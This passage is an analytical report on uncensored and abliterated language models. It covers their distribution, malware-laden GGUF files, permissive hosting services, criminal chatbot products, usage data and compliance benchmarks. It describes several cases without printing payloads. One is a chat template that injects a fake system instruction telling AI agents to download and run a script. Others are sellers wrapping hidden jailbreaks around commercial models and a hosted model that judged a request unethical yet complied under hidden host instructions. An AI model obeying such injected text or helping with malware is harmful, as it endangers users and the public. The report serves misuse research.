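Researchers with access to Hugging Face's internal records can count downloads more accurately. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used records with duplicates removed and describes the public figures as less precise. Even an exact count of downloaders wouldn't show whether they opened the model or what they did with it.

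Compressed copies help make models hard to remove, but it is unclear how much they are used. Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. Yet mradermacher, which specializes in compressing models, had over 21% of all downloads in the same dataset. Both figures can be right only if the labels missed many compressed files or mradermacher's most popular files weren't compressed. Sokhansanj warns that the labels are unreliable, so the low download share doesn't establish that the copies are unused.

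### Malware in the files

People who download uncensored models from strangers risk getting malware. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five with malicious files. All five had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. Together they had 2,428 downloads, though Düzgün acknowledges that this is not a count of people, even though the title says "victims".

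The attacks used GGUF, a common file format for compressed models. A GGUF file contains the weights and a chat template, a small program that prepares each message before the model reads it. Anyone who controls the template can add instructions that the user never sees. Attackers can also hide data after the weights, because the software that loads the model ignores anything there.

An account called Mir2k used both features. It hid a Windows program at the end of two model files. The program gives an attacker remote control of a computer. On 26 November, the account changed the templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Pasting the command into Windows would unpack and start the hidden program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to these two models. Copies from before 26 November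 contain the hidden program but not the instruction to display the command, so many people who downloaded them may have escaped infection.

The other three models, from a second account, targeted AI agents that can run commands on their user's computer. When a user typed "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for the agent to download and run a script, so the attack didn't need the user to copy anything.

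Five repositories out of 3.27 million is very few, and the risk isn't confined to uncensored models, since the repository with the suspicious download count posed as an OpenAI privacy tool. But the way uncensored models spread helps attackers, because users are used to downloading compressed copies from accounts they know nothing about. Mir2k's most downloaded file, for example, had "Huihui" in its name and looked like another copy of a huihui-ai model.

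Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. An identical copy of one of the malicious files was still available on Ollama that day, with 173 downloads.

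## Services that sell uncensored or lightly filtered access

A hosting service spares its customers the risk of running a stranger's file and the cost of the hardware. The cost matters more, because the strongest open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model Z.ai released in August 2026, has 754 billion parameters, according to a model card on AlphaNeural. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it would take up about 377 gigabytes and fill sixteen 24-gigabyte graphics cards. Most people who uncensor models work with much smaller ones. 10a Labs found that 41% of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop.

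Hosts charge by the token for access to the large models. In October 2026 abliteration.ai, an American company that sells uncensored models, charged $3 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for its version of GLM-5.3, according to LiteLLM's *Abliteration*. At those prices, a thousand 500-token questions with 1,000-token answers would cost $6.50.

In exchange, customers give up some of the independence they would have running a model at home. A host usually has their payment details and could filter their requests or close their accounts, though many of these companies advertise that they don't look at requests.

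### Venice.ai

Venice.ai sells access to closed models as well as uncensored ones. 10a Labs counted 144 models on the service for text, images, video and audio, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini. Venice doesn't have the weights of these closed models, so it presumably passes requests on to their developers, whose safeguards still apply. But if Claude refuses a request, the customer can switch to an uncensored model in the same account.

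Venice's best-known uncensored model is the Dolphin model it commissioned. Venice also sells an uncensored role-play model, two image generators for sexual content, and a version of GLM 4.7 Flash that someone modified with Heretic to remove its refusals. Access is cheap, at $0.20 per million input tokens for Venice Uncensored 1.1 and $0.50 for the role-play model. According to Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, Venice made the role-play model the default for all its users, so people could get an uncensored model without choosing one.

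Venice reports that the commissioned model refuses only 2.2% of requests. OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* compares this figure with refusal rates of 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The test questions must have been ones that tend to provoke refusals, since few people would pay for an assistant that turned down most of their everyday requests. The model probably does refuse very little, but the comparison with Claude is much less reliable because the announcement doesn't describe the questions or specify a version of Claude.

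Some of Venice's safeguards have depended on what the customer pays. Taylor's *Unleashed AI* describes a limited free plan and an $18-a-month plan that offers unlimited use, stronger models and the option to turn off the remaining "Safe Mode" filters. Venice required only a subscription to remove these filters, whereas Anthropic relaxes its filters only for customers it has vetted.

Venice keeps chat histories in the user's browser instead of on its own servers, according to Taylor. OpenRouter likewise advertised the commissioned model as having no server-side storage or filtering. Keeping no chats on the server protects people with good reasons for privacy, but it also prevents the kind of account monitoring that Anthropic relies on.

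In 2025 Certo, a company that sells software for finding spyware on phones, tried a handful of harmful requests on Venice, which complied with all of them. Venice wrote a fluent phishing email in the style of a bank alert. It also wrote a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, and suggested ways to make it stealthier. When asked for ransomware, it gave a warning about ethical use and then the code. When asked for an app to spy on people through their Android phones, it supplied several files, including one that would restart the app whenever the phone restarted.

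The spyware test also suggests how the service gets such answers. In its displayed reasoning, the model described the request as unethical, then checked its instructions and concluded that it had to comply. Those instructions apparently came from Venice and told the model to answer even harmful questions. A host can therefore reduce refusals by adding hidden text to each conversation, without editing the model.

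Certo's tests are weak evidence of how dangerous Venice is. Taylor calls the code functional but describes no attempt to run it, and a script that encrypts a folder does far less than ransomware that can get into a company's network and past its defences. The article also says ChatGPT would firmly refuse such requests, but reports no test of this. Certo has an interest in the result, since it advertises its phone scanner in the same article. The tests do show that Venice's filters, as Certo used them, did not stop blatant requests for malware.

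### Abliteration.ai and its optional safeguards

Abliteration.ai, named after the technique, is a Palo Alto startup founded in 2025. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes the company's launch of an uncensored GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, weeks after Z.ai released the original. The company makes its money from hosting and doesn't let customers download the modified weights. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify the company's statement that it edited the model itself.

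In October it added a cheaper model made from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, at $1 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘ at the Worst Possible*, points out that the model launched in the same week that two serious flaws were disclosed in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Website owners were still rushing to install the fixes. The company pitched the model at product owners and defenders, but attackers could use it to look for sites that hadn't installed them.

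The company reports on its *abliterated-model* page that an earlier model refused 3 of 100 harmful requests in the company's own test. Outside evidence is thin but consistent with this. Wright cites a TechCrunch report in which the service agreed to write code for stealing passwords from the Chrome browser and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Its agreement doesn't show that the help was correct, and it would take an expert to assess the pathogen help in particular.

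An Abliteration.ai spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company therefore has some way of blocking a subject, but it has chosen not to block malware or pathogens.

For everything else, it sells a separate product called Policy Gateway. A customer who wants safeguards writes a set of rules, then sends requests to a special address that applies them. For each request, the gateway can:

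- allow it;
- refuse it;
- rewrite it, for example to remove insults;
- redact it, for example to hide a patient's personal details;
- escalate it to a member of the customer's staff.

Customers can also test a rule on live traffic before enforcing it, and log every decision. Requests sent to the ordinary address skip all of this. In *Uncensored LLM API with developer-owned controls* (2026), the company tells customers, "Your application still owns legal, safety, and policy controls."

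Safety here is entirely opt-in. The gateway works well for customers who want to prevent misuse by their own users, but it doesn't protect the public from customers who intend harm. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on an uncensored model. The bank doesn't want the chatbot to explain how to get into other people's accounts, so it has good reason to turn the gateway on. A fraudster using the same model won't buy it.

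Cost could also put off some well-meaning customers. In spring 2026, the *Policy Gateway* page listed plans starting at $300 a month. That price included 60 million tokens, or $5 per million, about what the company then charged for ordinary use. But a hobbyist who used only a few dollars' worth of tokens would have had to pay at least $300 a month to get any safeguards.

According to its *Trust Center* (2026), the company keeps account data while an account is active and billing records for about seven years, and it processes payments through Stripe. Under its *Zero Retention* policy (2026), it records the time and token count of each request but by default stores neither the prompt nor the answer. If the police asked about a paying customer, the company could probably tell them when and how much that person used the service, but not what they asked about. The company's *Developer Guides*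 mentioned an anonymous free tier in May 2026, so some users may not leave even a billing record.

A host that keeps no records can still filter prompts. Abliteration.ai has to process each prompt in memory to answer it, and a classifier could check the text then without saving it. Anthropic keeps no records of some Fable customers' requests, but its real-time classifiers still check those requests.

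The company defends its approach by arguing that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do. Its co-founder, who goes by Devon, wants defenders to be able to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Some security firms find such models valuable for testing, while others prefer to fine-tune their own. SC Media also reports that the company was working on measures against violence and had no robust identity checks yet. Fame Systems describes more reluctance to add such checks, saying the company thinks they are a poor way to tell legitimate users from abusive ones and worries that access barriers would shut out smaller providers.

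Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to come back, and they give investigators someone to look for. The first objection is still partly right, because a passport doesn't establish what its holder intends, and a criminal can borrow one. Anthropic also asks for evidence of professional work when it vets users, which is more relevant to intent. A defender who passed such a check would lose some time and privacy. It is hard to see why the company couldn't require one at least for its most capable model.

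### Who sets the filters at other hosts

Other providers fall between Anthropic and abliteration.ai, with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service near the strict end. In 2025 it filtered both requests and answers for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm by default. Customers could adjust the thresholds, but they needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. Abliteration.ai uses that requirement to promote its own service and publishes a guide for Azure customers who want full control over the filters.

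Amazon's Bedrock, which hosts models from many developers, left more to the customer. Its Guardrails product could block harmful subjects and hide personal information, but a customer had to set it up and attach it to an application. Optional filters are therefore normal in the mainstream market, but most models on Bedrock still had their refusal training, so a customer who ignored Guardrails had some protection left. An uncensored model has almost none if the customer declines the host's optional filters.

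Small companies can filter by default too. ElectronHub, which resells access to other companies' models, automatically scans requests and blocks those that involve child sexual abuse material, illegal activities such as making bombs, or other real-world harm. It also promises customers that it can't see what they ask, which is compatible with automatic scanning as long as no person reads the text and nobody stores it. ElectronHub says it filters partly to comply with the policies of the companies that supply its models, whereas a host that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has no supplier to satisfy.

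At the permissive end, *Uncensored AI Chat*, the front page of unbottled.ai, advertised 128 models in December 2026, 15 of them uncensored or abliterated. Visitors could start with free credits, without signing up, and set the filter themselves. A host like this doesn't know who its users are, so it has given up the main safety advantage it could have had over a model run on a home computer.

Resellers weaken that advantage further. Orrevan is a service hosted in Frankfurt, and its *Private Intelligence* lists models with the same names as abliteration.ai's. Orrevan's November 2026 prices for the three current models were exactly 50% higher than the abliteration.ai prices LiteLLM recorded in October, so it is probably reselling them. If so, abliteration.ai sees one large customer and doesn't directly know who is typing the requests. It could cut off Orrevan, but it couldn't ban an individual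 abuser without Orrevan's help.

AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* pools several hosts behind one address. When a customer requests an abliterated GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek model, the router picks a provider and automatically tries another if the first fails. AllModels presents this as a matter of price and reliability, but it would also reduce the effect of one host shutting down or adding filters, and customers might not notice the change.

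### Chatbots sold to criminals

Venice and abliteration.ai present themselves as services for lawful users, but other sellers advertise directly to criminals. The best known of these products, WormGPT, appeared on hacking forums in 2023. Its seller said it ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. The security company SlashNext asked it for a phishing email and found the result unsettlingly persuasive. The seller closed WormGPT in August 2023 after a burst of publicity, and many imitators followed.

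*Malla* (2024), by Lin, Cui and colleagues, was the first systematic study of this market. The researchers found only eight language models behind the 212 malicious services and projects they examined. Some sellers used uncensored open models. Others jailbroke commercial models, and the researchers uncovered 182 prompts written to get around the safeguards of public services.

The second method needs very little technical skill. The customer types a request into a page with a menacing name and logo. The seller's program adds a hidden jailbreak, sends both to an ordinary commercial model, and presents the answer as the output of a criminal AI. Products like this depend on the guarded deployment they claim to replace. If the model's operator blocks the jailbreak or bans the seller's account, the product stops working for every customer at once.

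Some products in the Malla study could write working malicious code, while others were of little use. Trend Micro, a security company, concluded in 2024 that most new criminal chatbots were jailbreaks for existing services and that sellers rarely trained models of their own. It also suspected that some of the advertised products were scams. Buyers of illegal software are unlikely to get a refund, so sellers have little reason to deliver what they promise.

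Later investigations found that newer services also relied on existing models. In 2025 Cato Networks, another security company, examined two chatbots sold as WormGPT. One used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Xanthorox appeared the same year, and its seller promised a custom-built AI running on private servers. Google's threat researchers reported in early 2026 that it actually relied on several commercial and third-party products, including Google's own Gemini.

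Free versions follow the same pattern. 10a Labs describes a GitHub user who published a "master hacker" chatbot and a malware generator, both running on an ordinary Dolphin model. Their instructions, connected tools and interface design made them malicious. 10a Labs also found 110 projects that mention Telegram, where a bot can offer an uncensored model to people who have never installed one.

The criminal brands can still do harm, because a disguised commercial model can write a good phishing email. But these findings give buyers little reason to pay extra for them. Taylor puts the price of WormGPT and FraudGPT, a similar product, at hundreds or thousands of euros, against $18 a month for Venice, and forum users have been recommending Venice to each other. At least one WormGPT clone on GitHub uses either Venice's service or the model that Venice commissioned instead of an underground supplier.

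## Who uses uncensored models, and for what

Nobody knows how many people use uncensored models or what most of them ask for. Models on home computers leave no record that outsiders can see, and many hosts that sell uncensored access promise not to keep prompts. Researchers have to infer use from the software people publish, the traffic through a marketplace, and the servers people leave open to the internet, none of which is a representative sample.

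### What people build

10a Labs searched GitHub for projects that mention uncensored models. It found 44,705 candidates and kept 1,643 that used such a model, recommended one or selected one by default. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were document-processing tools. The rest included coding tools and 92 projects for sexual roleplay or stories.

10a Labs classed 411 of the projects (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. The full set of projects included only 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, so at least 145 of the 411 were something else. Some were presumably fraud tools, and others may have been sexual chatbots.

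The remaining 75% were "ambiguous", meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The sorting had no category for harmless projects, so a program that summarises its owner's letters would count as ambiguous if it ran on an uncensored model. As with the Hugging Face count, nobody checked the automated sorting by hand.

Lin and colleagues had done a similar search by mid-2025, with a very different result. Two security professionals spent seven days reviewing 1,045 GitHub projects and found 229 that ran on uncensored models. They judged only 14 of these (6%) to be malicious. Those 14 were for sexual roleplay or stories, apart from some odd cases such as HitlerGPT, which imitates Hitler's speeches. Most of the others ran locally and had benign purposes, such as document processing or voice assistance.

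The definitions probably explain much of the gap between 6% and 25%. Lin and colleagues defined "uncensored" more broadly, so their 229 projects include ordinary software whose programmers may not have cared about refusals. 10a Labs also searched for terms that describe applications, which would turn up projects that advertise what they do, and its data run to March 2026. Human review makes the lower figure more reliable for the projects it covers, but neither percentage measures use. The projects 10a Labs found had about seven stars each (GitHub's version of a bookmark), and many may have no users except their creators. Criminals with profitable tools also have little reason to publish them.

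Lin and colleagues also looked at websites, which are closer to what ordinary customers see. They started with 853 services that seven AI directories listed as uncensored, and narrowed the list to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They identified models behind 65 of these by reading settings pages, discussion boards and network traffic, and found that 52 of the 65 used at least one uncensored open model.

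Of those 52 sites, 37 offered sexual roleplay, 15 offered general uncensored chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered sexual stories. Some offered more than one. Two of the seven directories list only adult chatbots, so the sample was skewed towards sexual services.

One of the roleplay sites, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users according to its page on the chat platform Discord, and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. The researchers found at least 183 paying accounts, counting only those that said they had paid. The site bans prompts that involve child sexual abuse, but some users got around the ban by having an adult character play a child.

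### Traffic through OpenRouter

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has the largest set of usage data, covering more than 100 trillion tokens. About 52% of the tokens processed by open-weight models were for roleplay, and 15% to 20% were for programming. Across all models, open and closed, programming was the largest use and passed 50% in late 2025.

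These figures describe open-weight models in general, most of which still have their refusal training. The roleplay category combines adult material with role-playing games and other creative dialogue, so the study can't show how much of the 52% was sexual.

OpenRouter sorted only about 0.25% of prompts into subjects, using an automatic classifier that read up to the first 1,000 characters. The prompts came from customers who had agreed to the analysis in return for a discount. People with something to hide were probably less likely to agree, and so were people who value privacy. The data also exclude anyone running a model at home, which matters because small models are the ones people most often run themselves.

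Token counts may understate roleplay's share of requests, because programming requests often include more than 20,000 tokens of existing code, while other requests are much shorter.

Usage also varies between models. Roleplay made up only about 33% of traffic for Chinese open-weight models, while programming and technology together made up 39%. This is a reason not to treat Qwen's popularity among people who uncensor models as evidence of what they use it for.

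The table shows these results alongside the labels that uploaders gave uncensored models, which Lin and colleagues sorted by keyword. A model or website can appear under more than one heading.

| Evidence | Roleplay and stories | Hacking and malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on 11,598 uncensored models (Lin and colleagues) | 30% sexual roleplay, 20% sexual stories | 4% offensive cybersecurity |
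| 52 websites (Lin and colleagues) | 37 sexual roleplay, 8 sexual stories | 10 |
| 229 GitHub projects (Lin and colleagues) | 6% | None judged malicious |
| 1,643 GitHub projects (10a Labs) | 6%, sexual only | 16% cybersecurity tools, lawful or not |
| Open-weight traffic on OpenRouter (Aubakirova and colleagues) | About 52%, sexual or not | Not separated from programming |

Roleplay is far more common than hacking except in 10a Labs' GitHub data. Programmers publish tools on GitHub, but people who only want to chat with a fictional character have nothing to publish there. Roleplay is therefore probably the most common specialised use of uncensored models, though general chat may be more common, and nobody knows what people discuss in it.

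### Servers left open to the internet

Some people who run their own models accidentally expose their use to outsiders. Ollama, the program many of them use, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, often with no password.

*Silent Brothers* describes a search for such servers by Censys, which scans the internet, and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Over 293 days they found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. Many appeared only briefly, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Between a third and just over half of the servers were on home or other telecom networks, depending on the method of classification, and many of the rest were on rented cloud machines.

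At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. This is a lower bound because the researchers could read only some of the instructions, and a model with its refusals already removed doesn't need such instructions.

A Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026) reports a broader measure from the same research. The researchers could read the instructions for roughly a quarter of the models they saw, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm. The possible harms included hacking, harassment, scams, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material.

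Instructions show how an owner set up a model, but not what anyone asked it. The person asking may not be the owner. SentinelLABS warns that strangers can use an open server to write spam or phishing emails while its owner pays for the electricity. The sample also misses careful criminals, who wouldn't leave a server open to researchers. The scan is better evidence that unmonitored computing power is easy to find than of how people use it.

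### The reasons people give

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for roleplay partly because content filters restrict them less. That is plausible for erotic or violent fiction, but closed models still handled 42% of roleplay traffic on OpenRouter in late 2025, down from about 70% in May. Much roleplay evidently gets past closed models' filters or never triggers them. Price and the freedom to adapt a model to a particular character probably matter too.

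Privacy is harder to measure, since the people who care most about it are the least likely to appear in any dataset. The document-processing tools on GitHub suggest that some users want to keep their files on their own machines. An ordinary open-weight model would also allow that, so privacy better explains why people run models at home than why they remove refusals. Users have reason to do both when a subject is private and likely to provoke a refusal. Lin and colleagues found 390 uncensored models labelled for medical advice or anatomy, and suggest that ordinary models are more likely to refuse questions on such sensitive subjects.

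Other users object to the refusals on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told NPR in an interview carried by WYSU that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He compares a language model to a search engine and believes that anyone who makes a tool must expect some criminal use. He also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

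Weidmann's concern about control has some support, since Anthropic once quietly weakened Fable's answers to some users. But his remedy, abliteration, is much too broad for the complaint, because removing one restriction this way usually removes most of the others. Someone who thinks a company is too prudish about sex or too cautious about politics doesn't need a model that will also help with pathogens.

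Some people need these models for work. Noam Schwartz of Alice says they are useful for cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, says police may use one to simulate attacks. Courts have also had trouble with models refusing requests. These uses are credible, but no survey shows how common they are.

It's often impossible to tell professional users from criminals by the product they choose. WhiteRabbitNeo, for example, is an uncensored model marketed to security teams, but Cisco's threat research group, Talos, says it is popular with cybercriminals and readily writes phishing emails. Lin and colleagues list its website under hacking and malicious code.

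### What is known about criminals and extremists

Lin and colleagues looked for direct evidence of criminal interest in uncensored models on the underground forums Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums. They searched for the models' names, filtered the results for terms related to language models, and read what was left. They found 32 relevant listings, which together mentioned 61 models. The main purposes were sexual roleplay, malicious code and hacking.

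About 20 of the listings promoted finished applications. In the others, experienced users explained how to build one at home, as a free alternative to criminal brands such as WormGPT. One shared a script for a program called DarkGPT and recommended four uncensored models to run it on. A forum member who follows such a guide doesn't need a seller, so investigators have no seller to watch or arrest.

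Thirty-two is a small number, and the search would have missed private chats and anyone who discussed uncensored models without naming one. The listings show that some criminals want these models and know how to get them, but not that they have used them successfully.

Other reports are anecdotal. WYSU describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The person may have been boasting, and nothing in the account confirms that they asked the question or got a usable answer.

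Criminals also have practical reasons to avoid uncensored models. Cisco Talos points out that the better ones need more computing power than many people have at home, and that sellers of criminal chatbots often cheat their customers. It concludes that many criminals misuse mainstream services instead. Cheap hosted access to large uncensored models makes the lack of computing power less of an obstacle.

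### Misuse on guarded services

The record for guarded services is much fuller. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and could study what each had done. About two thirds had used Claude for offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). No comparable figure exists for any uncensored model.

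The users behind the worst cases were often organised and skilled. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. One group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Other users ran fake dating apps or built systems to identify dissidents. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical misuse.

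The person using an account also isn't always its owner. Criminals stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic suspects they belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money for it. Thieves like these can use a strong commercial model for free, so they have less reason to use an uncensored one.

OpenAI's cases lean towards propaganda and fraud:

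- In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two banned groups of accounts, probably from China. One wrote social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills.
- In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covered a Cambodian operation that ran romance scams, fake investments and fake police calls.
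- In October, Russian operatives turned out to have used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local staff apparently had no idea whom they worked for.

The operators gain little from a model without refusals, because they seldom ask for anything a guarded model would refuse. A comment about electricity prices looks the same whether a worried resident or a foreign government asked for it, and a romance scammer's messages are mostly small talk.

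The most serious recorded consequences involve terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, keeps a list of plots and attacks in which people got practical help from AI. By July 2026 the list had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 different tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The totals don't separate guarded services from uncensored models, and they don't show that AI caused the deaths, since an attacker might have managed without it.

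### Why the two records can't be compared directly

Guarded services account for most of the well-documented cases of misuse, but they also have far more users, and their operators can look for misuse and publish what they find. The number of documented cases is therefore not enough to show that guarded services are more dangerous.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a guarded service has 100 million users and one in 100,000, or 1,000 people, seriously misuses it. The operator catches 300 of them. Suppose also that uncensored models have a million users and one in 2,000, or 500 people, misuses them, but only five of these people come to public attention. The guarded service would have 60 times as many recorded cases, even though a user of an uncensored model would be 50 times as likely to be an abuser.

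The same record would also fit if users of uncensored models were no worse than anyone else. In that case, there would be 10 abusers among the million, and probably none would be caught. Five known cases are hard to distinguish from none when nobody is looking systematically, so the sparse record on uncensored models is weak evidence either way.

Cases of misuse on guarded services may also involve other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. An earlier edition (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI can see what happens on its own service. If the same people take a refused request to a model on their own computer, that step is missing from the record, and the case still counts as misuse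 of ChatGPT.

The threat reports show that filters and bans haven't driven skilled attackers away from guarded services. The Russian video operation came back after OpenAI had disrupted it. Those attackers could have used uncensored models, and presumably stayed because the commercial ones were better or more convenient. But threat reports can't include the people who left. Seized computers would be a fairer source, because programs that run models at home may save conversations to disk, and investigators could then count how often each kind of tool was used in the same set of crimes.

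## How often guarded and permissive models comply with harmful requests

Researchers can rarely read criminals' conversations with AI models, but they can send the same harmful requests to guarded and permissive models and measure each model's compliance rate, which is the share of requests it answers instead of refusing. Published rates range from nearly zero to 100%, depending on the model, the requests and how the responses are scored.

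### How a compliance test works

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested models with 50 requests on subjects such as phishing, election disinformation and evading regulations. A DeepSeek model drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. Sokhansanj avoided the well-known public test sets because people who uncensor models may have trained those models on them, which would inflate the results.

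The testers also choose how to frame each request. A question about getting into a locked phone could come from a thief, the phone's owner or a police officer. If the user adds "I stole it", the model has an obvious reason to refuse. If the user claims to be a researcher, the model's response depends partly on whether it accepts that claim.

Testers usually run open-weight models on their own machines, where refusal training is the only safeguard. A guarded service may also have filters. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine hosted models and counted a block by a filter as a refusal. Eight of the nine model names referred to whatever version the provider was running at the time, so anyone who repeats the study may be testing different versions.

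Many answers are neither clear compliance nor clear refusal, so studies need rules for scoring them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as compliance if it gives the harmful content after a disclaimer or includes the harmful details in fiction. It counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on the subject but leaves out anything usable. Sokhansanj was stricter and counted partial answers as compliance, which gives a higher rate for the same answers.

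Most testers use another AI model to mark the answers, and the choice of model affects the results. Sokhansanj marked 300 answers by hand and compared these marks with those of five AI models. On whether a model had complied, GPT-5's marks matched the human marks in 99.7% of cases, but Llama 3.3's matched in only 68.3%. Sokhansanj therefore used GPT-5 for the full test.

A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so some testers also check for needless refusals. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) includes both requests for help with cyberattacks and legitimate security questions that a model should answer.

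A model's safety score can depend as much on the choice of questions as on the choice of model. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives scores for six leading models of the time on two sets of harmful requests. A higher score means a safer model.

| Model | Weights | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 1.00 | 0.92 |
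| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 | Closed | 0.92 | 0.40 |

All six models look safe on the first test but differ greatly on the second, where a closed model scores lowest. Developers have since replaced these models, but the results are a good reason to distrust any single compliance rate reported without the test questions.

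### Compliance after people remove the refusals

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, chosen to cover the main model families and sizes, and five ordinary ones for comparison. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the ordinary ones with 19.2%.

The five ordinary models are a separate comparison group, so these figures don't show the same models before and after uncensoring. DeepSeek's reworked version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the group's average by complying with 39% of requests, although nobody had uncensored it. The other four averaged about 14%. Five models are too few for a precise baseline, but the gap between the groups is so wide that a more precise one would probably not change the conclusion.

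Only three of the 50 requests used a jailbreak, and those were simple. When asked for harmful instructions, such as how to write a phishing script, the ordinary models complied close to 0% of the time on average, and the modified models complied more than 75% of the time. The difference was smallest for requests that invited biased or stereotyped answers.

Uncensored models still sometimes refuse harmful requests. Sokhansanj counted errors and gibberish as non-compliance, but these made up only about 3% of the modified models' responses, so they account for only part of the 20% that did not comply.

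Model size made no consistent difference. A model with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones, and a compressed copy ranked second. Someone with an ordinary gaming computer can therefore run a model that complies with harmful requests about as often as the largest ones Sokhansanj tested. The test didn't measure how good the answers were.

### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the results of a pilot test published that July. The organisation asked 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, questions based on real terrorist activity. Two of the open-weight models were abliterated. The pilot covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list and produced nearly 2,500 responses, about 90 per model.

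Each test was a single message in English with no jailbreak. The testers framed the requests in three ways: the user wanted to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

The models fully refused in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content, which Tech Against Terrorism calls hedged compliance. A grader that only looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would count many of these as refusals. About a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search.

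The two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of requests but had little effect on the overall result. If every model received the same number of requests, excluding these two would raise the share of full refusals only from 57% to about 61%. Most of the useful answers must have come from models that still had their refusal training.

Compliance was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same. A researcher should get more help than someone who announces a plan to kill people, but the model cannot verify what the user says. Even a slightly cautious attacker will lie, so the 42% figure is the better guide to how often such a person could get help. Anthropic's vetting programme is meant to address this problem.

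Refusal rates also varied widely by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with about two thirds of requests about keeping an operation secret or having an AI agent plan one.

Compliance is similarly uneven in tests of more general harms. The models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) did not comply with 95% of requests about violent crime, but the figure was only 47% for requests for specialised advice. Overall compliance ranged from 8% to 38% across the models. Part of the unevenness is reasonable, because a question about knives or medicine usually has an innocent explanation, while a question about improvised chemical weapons is less likely to have one.

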